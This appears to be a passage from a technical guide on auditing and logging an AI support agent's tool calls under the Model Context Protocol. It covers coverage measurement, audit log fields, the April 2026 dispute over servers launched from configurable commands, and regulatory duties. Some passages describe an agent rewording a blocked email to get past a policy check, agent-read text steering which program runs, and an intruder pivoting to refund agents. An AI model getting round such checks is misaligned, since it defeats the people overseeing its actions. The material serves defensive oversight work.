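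The gateway and the payment service keep separate clocks, so a difference of two seconds could make a permit appear to follow its refund, and the refund would look like a miss. The retailer should measure the difference before treating such cases as misses. It should also match in reverse, from decisions to effects. If the gateway's log contained a thirteenth permit with no matching refund, the call might have failed, or the payment ledger might be incomplete, which would make the whole comparison unreliable.

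### How much a clean sample shows

After closing the gaps, the retailer checks whether they have stayed closed by drawing 300 effects at random from a large body of later records. Every one matches a decision, but the true miss rate could still be about 1%.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent random samples contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for large samples. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For example, with a miss rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no misses about one time in twenty.

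The rule applies only if the samples are random and independent. Running one test 300 times does not meet this requirement, because every run uses the same route. Drawing 300 entries from the gateway's log does not meet it either, because every logged entry has a decision by definition. The retailer would also learn little about refunds from a random sample of all effects. If refunds make up 20 in every 1,000 effects, a sample of 300 will contain about six.

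The retailer can check all 20 of its monthly refunds. If they all match, it knows that it missed none of the refunds in that month's ledger. The miss rate in future months could still be as high as 14%. For samples this small, (1 − p)ⁿ is a better guide than 3/n, which gives 150% for two samples. Singh and Srinivasa used the exact method where they found no harm. The true rate of harm could be up to 8% after 36 harmless runs, 19% after 14, and 78% after two. These limits apply only to tasks like the ones they tested.

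The original result of 12 out of 20 is also an uncertain forecast. The Wilson interval, a standard method that Dinu and Zeba use for success rates, puts the underlying coverage rate between about 39% and 78%. They caution that the interval is less reliable when cases are related. Five of the retailer's eight misses had the same cause, so turning off automatic refunds might remove most of the problem in a day.

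### What a log entry needs

The retailer can match effects to decisions only if its records have something in common. To trace a refund from the person who requested it to the payment, the retailer needs five kinds of information.

| Part of the chain | What to record |
|---|---|
| User | The person behind the request, even if the agent uses a shared account, and the ticket or task |
| Agent | The agent's own identity, the host application and its version |
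| Permit | A decision number, the verdict, the policy version, any human approval, and the times of issue and expiry |
| Call | The decision number again, the server, the tool, the arguments and the idempotency key |
| Effect | The outcome, its time, and the reference number that the outside system gave it |

The NSA recommends logging every use of a tool or model with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also recommends that logs record source information from HTTP headers and allow investigators to follow a sequence of actions across sessions. Repeated or malformed requests and authorization failures should be detected too, according to the agency. It considers incident response significantly harder without such logs, especially where several customers share a system.

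Kaul and colleagues' design creates a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt records the delegated permission, the exact version of the rules and the verdict of each authority the system consulted. Somebody outside the organisation can fetch those rules, repeat the decision and compare the answers. The system creates the receipt after evaluating the action but before the payment service acts, so the retailer would have to add the payment's reference number afterwards.

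Having an entry for every action is not enough if the entries are thin. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, measure the two things separately:

Action Coverage Rate = relevant actions with any entry / all relevant actions

Record Fidelity = average share of the necessary fields that survive, over the actions with an entry

Their Action Coverage Rate is similar to this reference's coverage rate, but it measures only whether an action left a record. It would count an automatic refund that the payment system logged afterward, even though no policy decision preceded the refund.

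Record Fidelity detects a different fault, which is missing fields within entries. Suppose an auditor needs the order, amount, card, time and outcome to reconstruct a refund, but the log has only the order, time and outcome. Every refund has an entry, but the fidelity is 60% because each entry has only three of the five fields. Nobody can use the log to tell whether refunds went back to the original card, however many entries it contains. Nian and colleagues prove that if no relevant entry contains a field that a rule depends on, compliance with that rule is undecidable. The retailer can therefore list the facts needed to test each rule in its policy and check that the log has a field for every one.

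The log should also include refusals, retries and approvals. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email. The agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log has only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent acted normally or found a way around the rule.

Their scale for protecting a log has four levels: no protection, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, entries linked by hashes so that later changes can be detected, and signed entries that an outsider can verify. Signing an old log can't prove that nobody altered it before it was signed. Strong protection can add little delay. Aegis, a tool from the same research group, checks each call and writes a signed, hash-linked record, and the two steps together added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. These methods protect existing entries but can't reveal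 a refund that was never logged.

Detailed logs are also a risk because exact parameters may include card numbers and addresses. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection rules but don't resolve it. For refunds, the retailer can store the payment service's reference for the card instead of the card number, which is enough to check whether a refund goes to the original card.

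### What MCP's trace fields supply

The July 2026 revision of MCP makes part of this easier. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it formally specifies the use of W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing identifiers between programs, so that one request can be followed across software development kits, gateways and later calls. Every step of a request has the same trace identifier, as well as the identifier of the step that led to it. If the host, gateway and payment server all pass on and record these identifiers, the retailer can collect the log entries for one refund with a single search.

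The identifiers don't show which user or agent was involved, whether anyone issued a permit, or whether the money moved. Passing them on does not create a log. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of requests to save space, which is fine for finding slow servers but would leave some refunds unrecorded. An auditor should check that the retailer keeps the full record of every consequential action.

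MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, according to the summary of *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an article by Duraphe for the privacy association IAPP. The article appeared in September 2026, two months after the revision. The claim about tracing is too strong if the Agentic AI Foundation's description is right. The claim about logging holds up better, because even with a common identifier, each implementer decides what to record and how long to keep it. Duraphe credits the revision with letting IT departments centrally control which agents may connect to which systems. That control can show that the retailer allowed its agent to use the payment service, but not who asked for a particular refund.

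The user's identity is the hardest missing detail to recover afterwards. The NSA noted in May that MCP does not define how to tie a session to an identity and leaves this to implementers. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* adds that the protocol keeps no lasting record of which person triggered a tool, and that shared service tokens hide the person behind a request. AuthZed sells authorization software and is arguing for its own approach, but its point about tokens applies to the retailer. Once the gateway holds the only token for the payment service, the service's ledger will list the gateway as the source of every refund the agent makes through it.

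The gateway therefore has to record the user before it replaces the credential. It can also write its decision number into the refund's reference field, if the payment service has one. The number then appears in both records, so the monthly comparison no longer depends on matching orders, amounts and times. The retailer can test this with one refund in the test account. If the number is missing from the ledger, it was lost somewhere between the gateway and the payment service.

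## Assigning responsibility for what remains uncovered

The retailer will still have connections that nothing checks, even if every refund in the payment ledger carries a decision number. The ticket supplier's translation connector runs in the supplier's cloud, and a remote server can do more than appears in its reply. The person who could act on each gap often works for another company and assumes the retailer has dealt with it. For example, the QGIS server leaves confirmation to the host.

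### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | The form of messages, the rules for conforming software, and the defaults in the official software kits | Decide whether order 4417 deserves a refund |
| Host makers | Approval prompts, built-in tools, how local servers start, and what the host logs | Find out what a remote server does with a call |
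| Server operators | Tool definitions, limits inside each tool, accepted tokens, and calls to further systems | Read the conversation behind a request |
| Deploying organisation | Which connections exist, who holds the credentials, the policy, and the contracts | Change a supplier's code |

The Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group already has several coverage problems on its agenda. According to its charter, the group considers how to treat a tool that changes after approval, how a client can verify a server before using it, and what a tamper-evident record of a call needs. It vets proposals and passes them to the groups responsible for the work. It leaves step-by-step instructions for hardening particular host applications to those products' documentation.

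Standards for gateways are also unfinished. The *Interceptors Charter* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes many proxies and gateways, most of which don't work with one another, and sets up a working group to standardise how software intercepts and validates an agent's operations. IETF's *Agent-Tool Proxy Modes* (2026), an August draft without the force of a standard, says that no specification yet defines how these intermediaries must behave. A buyer therefore has to put requirements such as failing closed into the contract. The NSA describes security proxies built for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when using them with sensitive data.

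Server operators have a few firm duties. A remote server that uses MCP's authorization rules must refuse tokens issued for other services, and it may not forward a client's token to another service that it calls. MCP's *Security Best Practices* explains that the other service might wrongly assume the MCP server had already validated the token. The retailer can ask its payment supplier whether its server follows both rules. With a free server, there may be nobody to ask, since the NSA notes that many popular ones no longer have active maintainers.

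The retailer is responsible for whatever depends on its own business, because maintainers and suppliers don't know rules such as finance allowing refunds only for faulty items. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends making a human accountable for an agent's behaviour, even when the agent decides alone over several steps. It also recommends defining accountability for interactions with outside systems, including for data received through an API. For the payment connection, the retailer would need to name its head of finance and a contact at the supplier who has agreed to report changes.

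### The April 2026 dispute

The official MCP software development kits start a local server by running the command in its configuration entry. In April 2026, Ox Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this behaviour a critical, systemic vulnerability. Some applications let a web form, or text that an agent has read, influence the entry. Whoever controls that input can choose which program runs on the machine.

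The dispute matters for coverage because the program starts before the client sends any `tools/call` request. A policy that begins with tool calls would not cover the program's launch, and the retailer's gateway would receive nothing.

Ox's largest numbers are its weakest evidence. It cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but a server started by a fixed command that its owner wrote isn't exposed in this way. The stronger evidence is that its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms and listed ten affected products. The list shows three as patched, six as reported and one with a warning. (Two of the ten share a CVE number, the public identifier for a flaw.)

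According to Ox, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol's architecture. Anthropic said the kits' way of starting servers is a secure default and that developers are responsible for sanitising what they pass to it. Ox wanted the official kits to accept only commands on an approved list, or only those declared in a manifest, presumably a file that fixes each command in advance.

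Other accounts disagree about how broad the problem is. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports the researchers' view that this was more than a one-off coding mistake. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, thinks Ox's report is worth reading but that its headline is broader than the technical finding. Dumbris (2026), in *Anthropic Said It's 'Expected Behavior,'*, makes a broader claim than Ox, that any process able to write to a local server's input can run commands on the operating system. Ox's advice on fixing the problem concerns the settings that start a server, which implies a narrower and more plausible claim.

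Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says the official kits don't try to protect the client from a malicious local server, because running the server already lets it execute code. It adds that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation. This is reasonable when a user knowingly starts a server, but it doesn't settle Ox's cases, in which somebody else influences what starts. The policy also counts injection bugs in the official kits as vulnerabilities, so the disagreement is over whether a kit that runs whatever command it receives has a bug.

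### Implementers or defaults

One argument for leaving enforcement to implementers is that a kit cannot tell a developer's laptop from a support laptop. The developer's laptop may need to run dozens of commands that would be alarming on the support laptop. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises the security company ARMO as saying that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a software package, and that teams should treat the two alike.

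An approved list can also be weaker than it sounds. Upsonic, one of the ten products in Ox's table, had such a list but did not sufficiently control the commands' arguments. Approving the whole command, including its arguments and an exact package version, would close that gap but requires local knowledge that the kit's maintainers lack. A new kit would protect products only once they installed it, not instantly as Ox claims, and it would do nothing for hosts that communicate with servers through their own code.

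On the other side, developers often keep the defaults they receive, and here many made the same mistake. Ox went through more than 30 separate disclosures, and most of the products in its table still had no patch listed. A safer default would keep later developers from repeating the mistake, and the kit could still offer an explicit setting for those with a good reason to run arbitrary commands. Auditors could then search the code for that setting instead of tracing every input that might reach a configuration entry.

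The case for a safer default seems stronger for starting local servers, though such a default would prevent less than Ox suggests. Even a fixed command can start a harmful package, and Ox says it got a test package into 9 of 11 MCP registries. The NSA also calls for both careful implementation and clearer protocol specifications.

Protocol rules work best where every deployment needs the same protection and software can test for it. MCP already has such rules, including one that requires servers to reject requests whose headers and body don't match. But refund conditions differ from shop to shop, so no protocol default can supply them.

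The retailer shouldn't wait for the dispute to be settled. It can let local servers start only from complete commands that a named person has reviewed, keep outside text out of those commands, and run the servers in a sandbox.

### Official guidance and its force

Four documents are likely to come up in an audit. The NSA's information sheet, the Center for Internet Security's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) and a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, deal with MCP directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers agents in general. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May.

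| Document | Advice most relevant to coverage | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| NSA information sheet, May 2026 | Add controls beyond those the protocol suggests | Recommendations, supplied without warranty |
| Joint guidance on agents, May 2026 | Define who owns the risk; make agents stop and escalate when uncertain | Recommendations |
| CIS companion guide, April 2026 | Let the server or gateway authorize calls, never the model; deny new capabilities by default | Voluntary guidance for applying the CIS Controls |
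| OWASP list | Treat unapproved servers and missing audit records as major risks | Beta version, in pilot testing |

None of these binds the retailer by itself. The NSA wrote its sheet as part of its work for national security systems and the US defence industry, and the accompanying press release, NSA (2026), calls the contents practical recommendations. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, wrote the companion guide with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* says that the guide "requires" approved lists and checks for changed capabilities, but CIS's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides* presents it as a set of recommendations, and an organisation chooses whether to follow it.

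Voluntary advice can gain force in other ways. A customer may write it into a contract, an insurer may require it for cover, or a court may consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions. The retailer should therefore check its contracts before treating any of the advice as optional.

The joint guidance would be the hardest to satisfy, because it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that issues refunds with no cap would be difficult to defend on that basis. One that issues small, capped refunds with a manager's approval would be easier to defend, though the guidance gives no threshold for low risk. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the retailer's situation, an agent that handles support tickets relies on cached authorization decisions, and an intruder who compromises a scheduling component moves from there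 to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance also warns that tools may operate outside a system's monitoring. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may involve third-party services.

The guidance divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators. The retailer is mainly an operator, so it is responsible for following the advice on deployment and operation. It can turn the advice on design and development into questions for suppliers, such as whether the agent has its own identity and whether its developers can roll back a faulty version.

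Following all four documents together takes some judgement. The NSA recommends logging exact parameters, while CIS prefers logging identifiers to logging sensitive content. The retailer partly satisfies both by logging a card reference in place of the card number. CIS also advises treating MCP's session identifier as session state and not as proof of identity. This is sound for older connections, but the July 2026 revision removed that identifier. CIS's page on the companion guide describes MCP as granting each capability individually. The protocol permits this but does not require it, and the retailer's `payments:write` token grants several capabilities at once.

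OWASP's entry on unapproved "shadow" servers corresponds to out-of-scope connections. *MCP08:2025*, its entry on missing audit records, warns that an unmonitored agent could carry out sensitive operations for weeks before anyone noticed. The list is useful for prompting questions, but a retailer could work through all ten headings without asking whether its policy should cover refunds.

### EU AI Act duties

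The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has no separate rule for tool connections. Its main duties on logging and human oversight apply to high-risk AI systems, so they cover a connection only when it is part of such a system. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, worker evaluation and credit scoring. A separate high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

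An agent that discusses kettles and issues refunds is probably not high-risk, but a new connection could change that. Suppose the retailer linked the agent to its personnel system and used it to rate support staff in Ireland. Rating workers falls within Annex III, and the Act would cover the retailer, although it is British, because people would use the system's output in the EU. The retailer would otherwise be a deployer, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. But under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, the party normally responsible for building it.

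| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is | What it probably means for tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risk and monitoring | The log should include consequential tool calls |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Stopping the agent should also stop it from starting further tool actions |
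| 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers of tools and components | Agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance | A bought tool server may need such an agreement; most free, open-source components are exempt |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Logs held only by a supplier may fall outside the duty to keep them |

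The last column involves interpretation, because the Act doesn't mention MCP. Even on a generous reading, these duties fall short of complete mediation. Article 12 requires events to be recorded, but it doesn't require a decision on whether to allow each one before it happens. A high-risk system that only logged payments after making them would have a coverage rate of zero, but could arguably still satisfy that article.

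None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A system already in use before the high-risk rules start to apply to it generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities face a separate deadline. People may disagree about whether a new tool counts as a significant change, so an organisation with a system near the boundary should record when it added each connection and what new effects the connection made possible.

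### Deciding what to do about a new gap

When the retailer finds a gap, it can disconnect the tool, route it through a check, or accept the gap for a limited time. Until somebody decides, any connection that can cause a consequential action should stay off, because leaving it on means accepting the gap without anyone taking responsibility for it.

The choice depends mainly on whether staff need the connection and whether an enforcement point can reach it. Three of the retailer's gaps lead to different answers:

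| Gap | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use the payment website through a staff login | Disconnect | Refunds already have a checked route, so staff lose nothing |
| Public replies through `update_ticket` escape the mail rule | Route through a check | Staff need to reply, and the gateway already receives these calls |
| The translation connector sends ticket text to another company | Accept until 31 December 2026 | Staff need translations, and the retailer has no enforcement point in the supplier's cloud |

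The person who accepts a gap should be the one responsible for the possible loss. A developer who finds a connection convenient can't accept a financial risk on behalf of the finance team. Whoever signs off on the gap also needs to know what the connection could do, not just what it has done. The five automatic refunds in one month, for example, don't limit how many could be issued the next month.

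For the translation connector, the record could be short:

- **Gap:** The connector sends the text of customers' tickets to a translation company, and the retailer can't check or log each transfer.
- **Owner:** The head of support, by name.
- **Reason:** Staff can't answer some customers without it, and the supplier expects to offer a setting that limits the fields it sends by December.
- **Other controls:** The ticket form rejects card numbers, and the contract names the translation company.
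- **Possible harm:** The company could receive everything customers write in their tickets, including health details or complaints about named staff.
- **Expiry:** 31 December 2026. The ticket system's administrator revokes the connector's access that day unless the owner has signed a new decision.

An exception's expiry date is useful only if something happens when it arrives. If a service offers credentials that expire, the retailer should set them to expire on the same date as the exception, so that the connection stops even if everyone forgets about it. Renewing the exception should require a current reason and a new review of the alternatives. If the supplier's setting still doesn't exist after two renewals, the retailer should treat the gap as permanent and decide whether to accept it.

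### A model disclosure

Customers, auditors and directors need to know which of the agent's actions the retailer can stop, which it learns about only afterwards, and which it can't detect. The retailer's disclosure might read as follows.

*Support agent: coverage on 30 September 2026*

*The agent reads orders and tickets, sends messages, issues refunds and searches product manuals for support staff.*

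| Status | Actions | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked unless a rule permits them | Refunds, emails and public ticket replies through the gateway; opening files outside the manuals folder | The retailer tested every known route on 28 September. All 20 of the agent's refunds that month matched an earlier permit. |
| Observed but not stopped | Opening product manuals; any refund that reaches the payment ledger without a permit | Laptops record each file opened. Finance compares the ledger with the gateway's log every working day, so it may find a refund only after the money has gone. |
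| Unseen | The translation company's use of ticket text; further steps inside suppliers' servers | The retailer has no record of these actions and can't estimate their number. The exception for the translation connector ends on 31 December 2026. The head of support owns it. |

"Blocked" describes a control that applies before an action happens, so the first row includes both the refunds the gateway permits and those it refuses. If the retailer switched the mail rule to observation-only mode for a week, that week's emails would move to the second row. The unseen row should never contain a zero, because the retailer cannot count actions it does not see.

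The public version can leave out server names, credentials and anything else that would help an intruder find an unchecked route. An auditor should receive the full inventory, the test results and every signed exception.
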